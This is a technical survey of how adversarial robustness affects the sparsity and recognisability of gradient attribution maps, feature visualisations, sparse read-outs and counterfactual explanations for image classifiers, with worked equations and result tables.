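Suppose two equally common classes have labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each component $x_i$ of the input is an independent Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $y\mu_i$. One component represents the object ($\mu_i = 1.0$), another represents the background ($\mu_i = 0.8$), and the other 400 are faint pixels ($\mu_i = 0.05$). The classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, so the gradient of its score is $w$ for every input, and the attribution map shows the weights.

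An adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving every component by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. This costs the classifier $\varepsilon |w_i|$ per component, or $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ in total, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The accuracy under attack is therefore

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon) = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu - \varepsilon \|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

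where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the clean accuracy, which is highest when $w = \mu$. With a positive budget, component $i$ adds at best $|w_i|(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon)$ to the numerator, so using a component whose mean is smaller than $\varepsilon$ can only hurt. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the best robust weights, up to a common scale:

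$$w_i = \mathrm{sgn}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon,\, 0)$$

This rule is called soft thresholding. It takes $\varepsilon$ off every mean and sets whatever would fall below zero to exactly zero. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the results are:

| | Standard weights | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Background | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Each faint pixel | 0.05 | 0 |
| Non-zero entries in the gradient | 402 | 2 |
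| Clean accuracy | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 61.1% | 87.3% |

The faint pixels hold 92% of the standard model's total absolute gradient and supply an average of 38% of its score for the correct class, so its crowded map is accurate. The robust model's nearly empty map is accurate too, because the gradient of a linear classifier shows exactly how it weighs its inputs. But the robust model loses almost five points of clean accuracy because it does not use 400 informative pixels.

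Robust training reduced the background's weight only slightly, from 80% of the object's to 78%, so changes to the background will still matter. Someone who saw only two bright spots in the map made after training might wrongly think that the model had learned to concentrate on the object.

Training against an $\ell_2$ adversary would have left the map unchanged. The adversary's best attack lowers the classifier's margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so the accuracy under attack is $\Phi(w \cdot \mu / \|w\|_2 - \varepsilon)$, and the standard weights $w = \mu$ are the best choice at every budget. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, these weights give about 87% accuracy under attack, and the gradient still has 402 non-zero entries. This result depends on all the components having the same variance. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, the variances differ, and $\ell_2$ training shrinks some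 weights but removes none.

### The dual norm

The linear case follows from a general fact about norms. If $g$ is a gradient and an adversary may choose any change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \delta \cdot g = \varepsilon \|g\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is called the dual norm. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, apply this to deep networks by treating the loss as linear near each training image:

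$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_*$$

To a first approximation, adversarial training is ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. With an $\ell_1$ penalty, shrinking a gradient entry by a given amount lowers the penalty equally whether the entry is large or small, so weak entries tend to go to zero. With an $\ell_2$ penalty, the reduction gets smaller as the entry shrinks, so there is little pressure to shrink small entries to zero.

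The approximation holds only when the perturbation budget is small enough that the loss is nearly linear within it. It also describes the gradient of the loss, whereas most attribution maps show the gradient of a logit. A network can make the loss gradient small by becoming very confident in the right answer, even if the logit remains sensitive to thousands of pixels. The approximation therefore doesn't fully explain why logit maps are sparse.

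Making a gradient small is also not enough to make it recognisable. Helland and VanHoudnos trained several versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Starting from random noise, they followed each network's gradient towards a chosen class for 2,048 steps. Adversarially trained networks often produced an image that looked like the class. Networks trained with only the gradient penalty produced recognisable parts, such as tyres or something like antlers. A network smoothed by defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs of another, mostly produced patterns that nobody could identify without knowing the target. When they gave the smoothness term in TRADES an enormous weight, the network classified every image as "ship". No attack can change that output, but following the network's gradient produced nothing meaningful.

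One paper concludes that recognisable gradients need both a smooth classifier and a loss that makes its decision boundary separate the classes. The evidence is the researchers' own visual judgement of the printed images. More robust methods did not always produce more recognisable images. TRADES with an ordinary weight was the most robust method they tested, but its images looked less like their classes than those from two less robust methods.

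Chalasani and colleagues proved that, in single-layer networks, an average step of stochastic gradient descent with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training shrinks the weights of a group of features if the budget exceeds the group's average strength. Strength measures how closely a feature is associated with the label. The further the budget exceeds the average strength, the faster the weights shrink. The proof assumes that the loss is convex and that the group is independent of the other features given the label. It describes one step, not the weights at the end of training, but soft thresholding produces the same pattern.

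They also show that sparse weights carry over to Integrated Gradients. If the network computes $F(x) = A(w \cdot x)$ for some smooth function $A$, then

$$\mathrm{IG}(x; u) = \big(F(x) - F(u)\big)\, \frac{(x - u) \odot w}{(x - u) \cdot w}$$

and a component with zero weight gets zero attribution.

Chalasani and colleagues have only experimental evidence for deep networks. In one experiment, they compared adversarial training with a conventional penalty on the weights. In logistic regression, the penalty made the attributions almost as sparse as adversarial training did. In convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, it was much less effective than adversarial training at similar accuracy. This counts against the simplest extension of their theory, because sparse weights don't seem to be the reason for sparse maps in deep networks, and a theory of those maps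 has to deal with the gradient directly.

### Two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues extend the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They analyse a two-class training method closely related to adversarial training. It minimises the sum of the ordinary loss, $\varepsilon$ times a term that measures how far an adversary can push the network's output towards the wrong class, and $\lambda$ times a weight-decay penalty. This method is equivalent to standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions, which don't include the usual cross-entropy loss, but the two gave similar results in their experiments.

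Their theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples and the number of hidden units go to infinity while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ go to zero at a fixed ratio $\alpha$. One schedule that meets the conditions uses as many hidden units as examples, $n$, and sets $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$. The trained networks then approach a Bayes classifier, meaning one with the lowest possible expected loss. If there are several, they approach one that minimises

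$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_* \, p(x)\, dx + \alpha [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

Here $p$ is the data density, and the Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the weights of a two-layer network must be to compute $f$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the dual norm is $\ell_1$, so training selects a classifier with a small average $\ell_1$ gradient. For a linear classifier the expression reduces to $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$, which is close to the elastic net, a standard penalty for finding sparse weights.

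The theorem describes a different mechanism from the one in the worked example. It covers only the sparsity that comes from choosing among equally good classifiers, which doesn't reduce accuracy. In the Gaussian case, there is only one best set of weights. As the budget shrinks towards zero, soft thresholding brings the faint pixels back, and all 402 entries are non-zero once $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. The map had only two non-zero entries because the budget was large enough to reduce the model's accuracy. Budgets in practice don't go to zero either, and robust models are usually less accurate on clean images, so both mechanisms probably contribute to the sparsity of real maps.

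The experiments support the role of the norm. To measure sparsity, Lunk and colleagues used Hoyer's index, which for a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

The sparsity index is 0 when all entries of the gradient have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. Rescaling the gradient doesn't change the index. This matters because robust training shrinks gradients overall, and a count of entries below a fixed threshold would rise even if every entry shrank by the same factor. In ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10, the index rose with the $\ell_\infty$ budget. With $\ell_2$ training, the gradients became smaller, but the index stayed roughly level and fell at larger budgets. Weight decay alone had little effect.

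The effect is modest. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, the index was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training, compared with a rise from 0.35 to 0.98 in the worked Gaussian example. Lunk and colleagues also report that very few gradient entries in a robust ImageNet model are exactly zero, though most are extremely close to it. The maps look emptier than this because the researchers scale each one by its largest values, which turns everything near zero black.

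### Resemblance to the image and to the decision boundary

Sparsity doesn't explain why these maps also resemble the object. One early explanation is that the gradients of robust models align more closely with their input images. Etmann and colleagues showed this in 2019, according to Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. The theoretical argument by Etmann and colleagues, as Lunk and colleagues describe it, concerns linear classifiers.

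The geometry is simple for a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin. The Euclidean distance from an input to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\, |\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the gradient. For inputs of equal length, moving the boundary further away is the same thing as turning the gradient towards the input.

This links alignment to $\ell_2$ robustness in particular. In the Gaussian example, the Euclidean distance from the centre of a class to the decision boundary is 1.62 for the standard model and 1.28 for the robust model. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distances are 0.12 and 0.91. Training against the $\ell_\infty$ adversary therefore made the gradient much sparser but less aligned with a typical input. Sparsity and alignment can change in opposite directions, although papers often treat them as a single benefit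 of robustness.

A gradient that resembles its input will look like a bird whenever the input is a picture of a bird. This is a weakness when the gradient is used as an explanation, and an edge detector's outline shares it.

Wang and colleagues relate the gradient to the decision boundary instead. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it points along the shortest path to a different answer. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and its boundary consists of flat segments that pass through some of them. If the segment nearest to an image lies in another region, the gradient at the image may not be perpendicular to any part of the boundary.

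Their proposition gives a condition under which the gradient is still a good guide. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient at the image, $x'$ for the nearest boundary point, and $n$ for the normal vector of the boundary there. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, everywhere in a ball around $x$ that includes $x'$. Then

$$\|n - g(x)\|_2 \le \lambda \|x - x'\|_2$$

This follows almost directly from the assumption, because the normal is the gradient at the boundary. The argument for robust models relies on earlier evidence that they have steadier gradients, which means a smaller $\lambda$. But a robust model also keeps its boundary further from the data, which increases the distance on the right-hand side. The bound improves only if $\lambda$ falls by more than the distance grows.

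For 1,500 ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the gradient at each image and the gradient at the nearest adversarial example they could find. The distance averaged 8.48 for a standard ResNet50, 1.61 for a model trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. These are Euclidean distances, so they would also fall if the gradients became shorter without changing direction. The $\ell_2$-trained model had the smallest distance, although $\ell_2$ training did not make gradients sparser in experiments by Lunk and colleagues.

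Wang and colleagues tested whether poor alignment with the boundary is the main reason for messy maps by replacing a standard model's gradient with the one at the boundary. The share of attribution inside the object's bounding box was 0.47 for both kinds of map, and the other scores hardly changed. They infer that one segment of the boundary isn't enough. Their alternative, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, uses the nearest adversarial example as the baseline. It raised the share inside the box to 0.54, compared with 0.50 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, and did better on their other measures. But all these scores are higher when attribution stays on the object, so a correct map would score low if the model relied on the background.

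### Gradients that stay close to realistic images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the resemblance through the data manifold, the small part of the input space where realistic images lie. A small change to an image has a part along the manifold, which leads to another realistic image, and a part perpendicular to it, which usually looks like noise. The gradient $\nabla f$ splits the same way into $\nabla_{\mathrm{on}} f$ and $\nabla_{\mathrm{off}} f$.

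They call a model off-manifold robust if random changes perpendicular to the manifold affect its output much less than random changes in general. For small Gaussian noise $u$ with off-manifold part $u_{\mathrm{off}}$, the change in the output is approximately $u \cdot \nabla f$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\mathrm{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\|\nabla_{\mathrm{off}} f(x)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}$$

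In the limit of small noise, a model's off-manifold sensitivity equals the share of its squared gradient that points away from realistic images. A model is therefore off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient points along the manifold of realistic images.

It is not obvious why adversarial training should favour gradients that lie mostly along the image manifold, because the adversary can change an image in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can reduce its sensitivity off the manifold without losing accuracy, because the training images don't vary in those directions. They test this hypothesis by experiment.

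Researchers trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including $\ell_2$ adversarial training, and used an autoencoder to estimate the data manifold. With little or no robust training, the models were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. As the training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell first while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The models' gradients were most similar to those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, at an intermediate strength, and more robustness beyond that point made them less similar.

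This account explains why $\ell_2$ training gives recognisable gradients, which the dual-norm argument can't. However, the measurements are indirect, because an autoencoder only approximates the manifold and the similarity score comes from the activations of AlexNet, an older image classifier, rather than from human judgments.

The account also conflicts in part with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal and a distractor, which is the part that is statistically independent of the label. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely within the signal, and they propose that gradients look right to people when they lie there. But anything that predicts the label belongs to the signal, including a background that tends to occur with the class. In the Gaussian example, all 402 components belong to the signal. The standard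 weights are the best possible ones, and robust training moves away from them. If photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the class, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the best possible classifier would use those patterns and its gradient could look like noise. Srinivas and colleagues could answer that such patterns add little once a classifier has used the visible features. The theorem doesn't settle how much they add, which is an empirical question.

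The manifold account also does not fit easily with the theorem of Lunk and colleagues, which assumes that the data have positive density throughout the region studied, and therefore that there are no off-manifold directions. Each theory may describe part of what happens in a deep network, but a proof of one does not support the other, because they rest on different assumptions.

### Aligned gradients without adversarial training

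Recognisable gradients also appear in models made robust by other means. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x + u)\big]$$

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by the class a network predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to it. This guarantees that the prediction stays the same within some $\ell_2$ distance of the image. Kaur et al. (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images, smoothed it, and changed photographs step by step to raise the score of another class, averaging the gradient over 20 noise samples at each step. The photographs came to resemble the new class, whereas the same procedure on a standard network made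 them look grainy. With more noise, the method tended to produce a single coherent object, and with less noise it scattered parts of the object over the image.

The evidence for randomised smoothing is a set of example images with no measure of alignment, but the contrast is easy to see. The images show that a classifier can have recognisable gradients without being trained on attacked images. This kind of smoothing is tied to the $\ell_2$ norm, so the dual-norm argument gives no reason to expect sparse gradients from it.

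Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained classifiers on clean images only and added a term to the loss that rewards gradients for pointing in a chosen direction:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C} \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x, t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $f_t$ is the output for class $t$, and $g(x,t)$ is the direction in which the image should change to look more like that class. The simplest choices for $g$ point from the image towards an arbitrary example of the class, or towards the average of the class's training images. A more elaborate choice subtracts a diffusion model's estimate for images in general from its estimate for images of the class. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, with and without a strong set of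 attacks.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ attack, ε = 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one example | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

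Training for aligned gradients thus produced considerable robustness, though adversarial training against the matching attack did better here. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-based method reached 65.96% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 46.04% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training. Increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients look more like the target classes and made the models more robust.

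Ganz and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment itself leads to robustness. Smoothness could also explain the result. The direction from an image to a class average changes very little when the image changes slightly, so a network that learns to match it also learns a steady gradient. A control with equally smooth targets that are meaningless to people would help separate the two explanations.

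The one-example result is the most awkward for someone reading an explanation. The researchers picked an arbitrary training image for each class and trained the network so that its gradients pointed towards that image. The gradients still describe how the network responds to small changes in its input, but their appearance comes partly from the image the researchers chose. A recognisable shape in such a map therefore need not be a feature that helps the classifier tell the classes apart.

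### From a clean map to a correct explanation

A messy attribution map can show what the model used entirely correctly, as in the Gaussian example. In deep networks, a clean map would be evidence of a correct explanation only if clean maps were more likely when the explanation is correct than when it isn't, but the dual-norm argument gives a reason to expect them in either case.

Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset with two input coordinates. In a central square, the labels are random, so every boundary through it is equally accurate. Training against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary produced boundaries there that ran largely parallel to the axes, so the gradient depends mostly on one coordinate at a time. Training against an $\ell_2$ adversary produced roughly diagonal boundaries, which use both. An analyst who saw the first model's map might conclude that one coordinate mattered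 more than the other, but that difference comes from the choice of norm, because neither coordinate predicts the labels inside the square.

Robust models also produce clean maps for classes they didn't predict. Lunk and colleagues took a photograph of a hummingbird and computed the gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The standard model's maps were unstructured noise, while the robust models' maps were sparser and more orderly, as they were for the correct class. They tested only one photograph, and a map for "goldfish" could legitimately show what would make the image more like a goldfish. Still, a viewer can't use the tidiness of a map to judge whether the image supports the label.

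A recognisable gradient can still reveal something true about a model. When Helland and VanHoudnos changed images towards "horse", riders often appeared on the horses. They then found riders in roughly 20% of the horse pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set. They offer this as an anecdote, and their concern was that a robust model might leak private training data. The result suggests that the model had learned to associate riders with horses, but it doesn't show whether the rider affected the label of any particular photograph.

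The gradient penalty can even remove a feature from the map while the model continues to depend on it. Suppose a classifier sees one pixel, whose value is usually near $+1$ in one class and near $-1$ in the other, and computes the score

$$s(x) = \max\big(-1,\, \min(1,\, 5x)\big)$$

Two ReLU units can compute this. At $x = 1$, the classifier withstands any change smaller than 1. The score is flat there, so the gradient is zero and the attribution map is blank, even though the classifier uses only this pixel. Lunk and colleagues expect their penalty to have a similar effect, making the gradient zero at many data points and sparse near the decision boundary. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $-1$ would correctly attribute the whole difference in score to the pixel. Someone with only the plain gradient would have to change the pixel from $+1$ to $-1$ and see the label flip to learn that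 the pixel matters.

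## Explanations built from a robust model's features

The plain gradient missed the pixel because it describes only very small changes to the input. Other methods follow the gradient for many steps, changing an image until some quantity inside the network reaches a chosen value, and then show the result to a person. They also address a weakness of attribution maps, which can show that a bird's head matters but not what about the head the network responds to. Whether the final image shows anything recognisable depends heavily on the network's training.

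### Inverting a representation

The representation $R(x)$ of an image is the vector of activations in the network's penultimate layer. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it has 2,048 entries. The last layer computes the label from this vector alone, so a pattern in the image can affect the label only by changing $R(x)$.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked for images that share a representation. They took a source photograph $x_1$ and a target photograph $x_2$, and used gradient descent to find a change that gives the source the target's representation:

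$$x_1' = x_1 + \underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\; \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

Researchers call this representation inversion. Ilyas and colleagues used nearly the same optimisation to build their filtered training set. Engstrom and colleagues ran the inversion on ResNet-50 networks with and without $\ell_2$ adversarial training, using 10,000 steps and almost no limit on the size of the change.

With the standard network, the resulting image often still looked like the source, although its representation was close to the target's. An image could look like a dog to a person but give the last layer almost the same numbers as an image of a crab. With the robust network, the result looked like the target, including when the search started from random noise or the target belonged to a class the network had never seen.

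A linear approximation shows why inversion fails on standard networks. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $R$ with respect to the pixels. Near the source, the smallest change that matches the target's representation is

$$\delta = J^{+}\big(R(x_2) - R(x_1)\big)$$

where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$. There are 2,048 equations and about 150,000 unknown pixel values, so a great many changes would work, and most of them need not resemble the target. If the representation is very sensitive to faint patterns, a tiny change is enough, and gradient descent finds one near the source. Adversarial training reduces that sensitivity. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of $\delta$, the standard network's representation still came close to the target's. The robust network's did not until the limit was far above its training budget of 3.

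Even when a large change is needed, the result may not be recognisable, as with the classifier that called every image "ship". The evidence that robust representations hold recognisable content is therefore the images themselves, which the researchers judged by eye.

An inverted image shows what information reaches the last layer, but not how that layer uses it. If the inversion of a bird photograph contains both a beak and a branch, either could be the reason for the label. The robust network was also less accurate on ImageNet, at 57.9% compared with 76.1% for the standard one.

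### Visualising one feature at a time

Feature visualisation looks at one entry of the representation. Starting from an image $x_0$, it searches for the change that raises entry $i$ the most:

$$x' = x_0 + \underset{\delta}{\arg\max}\; R(x_0 + \delta)_i$$

On standard networks, this search easily produces high activations, but the images tend to look like the starting image or abstract texture. Researchers usually constrain the search, for example by randomly shifting and rotating the image between steps or by allowing only natural-looking images. Engstrom and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the constraint. The constraint may also suppress patterns that the network uses, just as smoothing a noisy attribution map until a bird appears may do.

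With the robust network, the same entry of the representation produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images without such help. The pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the entry most. The researchers named two of these patterns "stripes" and "red limbs". They could add a pattern to a photograph and keep most of its original content by stopping the search as soon as the chosen entry became the largest.

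Checking that different starting images lead to the same pattern is useful, because it shows that the pattern doesn't come from the starting image. But the search shows what drives an entry to an extreme value, which ordinary photographs rarely do. An entry that responds most strongly to stripes may also respond moderately to fences and ribs, and moderate responses can decide a label too. Someone who takes the entry to mean "stripes" will misread the decisions in which it responded to something else.

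### Sparse read-outs

A full explanation of one class score would have to cover 2,048 visualised features and their weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made the list shorter by replacing the last layer and leaving the rest of the network alone. They fitted the new layer with the elastic net. For a numerical target $y$ and a matrix $X$ of rescaled features from $N$ examples, it solves

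$$\min_{\beta, \beta_0}\; \frac{1}{2N}\|X\beta + \beta_0 - y\|_2^2 + \lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\Big]$$

For classification, a corresponding loss takes the place of the squared error. If the features are uncorrelated, and $r_j$ is the average product of feature $j$ and the target, the solution is soft thresholding again, with some extra shrinkage:

$$\beta_j = \frac{\mathrm{sgn}(r_j)\max(|r_j| - \lambda\alpha,\, 0)}{1 + \lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

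With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, a feature with $r_j = 0.5$ gets a weight of 0.31 and one with $r_j = 0.1$ gets a weight of 0. Real features are correlated, and the fit may drop one because another carries the same information. A missing feature may therefore still be relevant to the class.

The researchers fitted the layer at a range of $\lambda$ values, from one that removes every feature to one that keeps nearly all. They chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate layer. The table compares the original (dense) layers with the sparse ones, and shows how much accuracy remained when each layer used only its ten most heavily weighted features. Places-10 is a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene.

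| Network | Dense, all features | Dense, top ten | Sparse, all features | Sparse, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 74.03% | 58.46% | 72.24% | 69.78% |
| ImageNet, robust | 61.23% | 28.99% | 59.99% | 45.82% |
| Places-10, standard | 83.30% | 83.60% | 77.40% | 77.40% |
| Places-10, robust | 80.20% | 76.10% | 77.80% | 76.60% |

Sparsity lowered the standard network's accuracy by less than two points on ImageNet and almost six on Places-10. On ImageNet, the robust network's top ten features recovered about three-quarters of the sparse layer's accuracy, whereas the standard network's recovered nearly all of it. Robust features may be easier to recognise individually, but on this dataset a person would have to look at more of them to account for the model's decisions.

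Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the result. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk five features that a layer used for one unnamed class, along with the features' weights. The workers then had to pick which of three photographs the model gave the highest probability for that class. Across 1,000 tasks per layer, they were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3%. This held whether or not the correct photograph belonged to the class, so the workers were predicting the model's output and not simply recognising the object.

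This is stronger evidence than a rating of how clear an explanation looks, because the workers' answers could be wrong. But the test compares sparse layers with dense ones, so it does not measure what robust training adds. The workers also saw much more of one model than of the other, because five features are about a quarter of those a sparse layer uses for a class but a tiny fraction of the 2,048 in a dense layer. Predicting a model's choice is also different from noticing that the choice is wrong, and testing whether people notice would require faulty decisions.

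A sparse read-out has an advantage over an attribution map because it gives each feature's exact contribution to the class score. The score is the sum of the feature values times their weights, plus a constant. Errors can enter only when someone describes what a feature responds to. In the robust ImageNet network, for instance, the features for "quill" seemed to include a feathery texture and a glass bottle in the background, but people inferred this from visualisations. The explanation applies only to the network with the sparse layer, so its users have to accept that network's accuracy.

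Sparse read-outs also work on text. Wong and colleagues fitted them to BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With only its five largest features, the dense layer reached 53.1% accuracy, which is close to chance. The sparse layer reached 90.4% with its five largest, the same accuracy as with all its features. These networks had no adversarial training, so the short list of features did not depend on robustness.

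### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an altered version of an input that the model assigns to another class. It answers a question such as "What would have to be different for the model to call this a leopard?" In the usual formulation, the search balances the new label against the size of the change:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; \lambda_c L(f(x'), t) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $t$ the new class, $L$ the classifier's loss, and $d$ a distance. Anyone can check the first part of the claim by running the classifier on the new image.

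On a standard network, this optimisation usually produces an adversarial example, because imperceptible changes are enough to change the label. On a robust network, gradient steps tend to add visible parts of the new class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* to generate images, fill in missing regions and turn pictures of one class into another. They used only one robust classifier per dataset and raised its class scores step by step.

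In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) produced counterfactuals for test images that their models had misclassified. The change towards the true class shows what the model failed to detect in the photograph, which is useful to someone checking the decision. They also applied adversarial training to images from outside the classes. This made the counterfactuals less distorted on some datasets, but on Restricted ImageNet their quality was about the same as with ordinary adversarial training.

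The norm that limits the change also affects what the viewer sees. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, used the $\ell_{1.5}$ norm, which lies between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. If $g$ is the gradient of the target class's score, the best small step under an $\ell_p$ limit with $p > 1$ changes pixel $i$ in proportion to

$$\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

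If one pixel's gradient is ten times another's, it changes by the same amount under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, ten times as much under $\ell_2$, and a hundred times as much under $\ell_{1.5}$. The $\ell_{1.5}$ limit therefore concentrates the change on the pixels that affect the score most, without reducing it to a few isolated dots as an $\ell_1$ limit might. The images stay close to the original, though some contain artefacts such as unnatural textures.

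These counterfactuals explain the robust model that produced them, but people often want to use a different model. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robust ResNet-50 used in this line of work classifies 57.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 87.8% for ConvNeXt, a large standard network.

### Combining a standard model's gradient with a robust one

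Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to produce recognisable counterfactuals for standard models using three networks, including the target classifier, whose decision they want to explain, and a diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise from photographs. The procedure adds noise to the original image, then uses the diffusion model to remove it in 100 steps. Each step also nudges the image towards both the new class and the original image.

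When the nudges followed a standard classifier's own gradient, hardly anything visible changed. The researchers therefore brought in a robust classifier. Let $v$ be the target classifier's gradient for the new class and $w$ the robust classifier's. If the angle between them is at most $\alpha = 30°$, the procedure uses $w$. Otherwise it moves $w$ onto the edge of a cone around $v$, in the direction

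$$u = \cos\alpha\, \frac{v}{\|v\|_2} + \sin\alpha\, \frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2}, \qquad w_\perp = w - \frac{w \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to the target classifier's. This operation is called cone projection. Because $u$ is only 30° from $v$, a small step along it always raises the target classifier's score for the new class, at 87% of the rate of a step along $v$ itself.

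In one study, 20 participants found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of the diffusion counterfactuals and 48.4% of the $\ell_{1.5}$ counterfactuals. They called 34.7% of the diffusion counterfactuals and 24.6% of the $\ell_{1.5}$ ones realistic. But this comparison used a robust classifier, which doesn't need cone projection, so it doesn't show how well the diffusion method explains a standard classifier.

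### Whose decision the image explains

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, measured the angle between the two gradients while generating counterfactuals for 100 images. The angle exceeded 60° in about 97.7% of cases, so the procedure almost always used the edge of the cone. The counterfactuals also looked much like those from the robust classifier alone, and the team concluded that the changes can't be credited solely to the target classifier.

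The formula helps to explain this. Three-quarters of the squared length of $u$ comes from the target classifier's gradient and one-quarter from the robust classifier's. But a standard classifier's gradient looks like noise, so the visible objects probably come mostly from the robust classifier's gradient. If the two gradients are at right angles, $w_\perp$ is $w$, the robust classifier's own gradient, whatever the target classifier is. The pictures for two standard classifiers could then be similar even if the reasons for their answers were quite different.

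As a control, Väth and colleagues applied the method to a network with random weights, which has not learned any class. They then used other classifiers to check whether the new images showed the intended class. For changes between similar classes, such as cheetah to leopard, the table gives the range across these other classifiers, excluding the robust one because it had helped to make the images.

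| Target classifier | Target classifier assigns the new class: with projection | Without | Other classifiers assign the new class: with projection | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 36–54% | 5–20% |
| Swin transformer | 90% | 71% | 41–64% | 6–28% |
| Random network | 0% | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |

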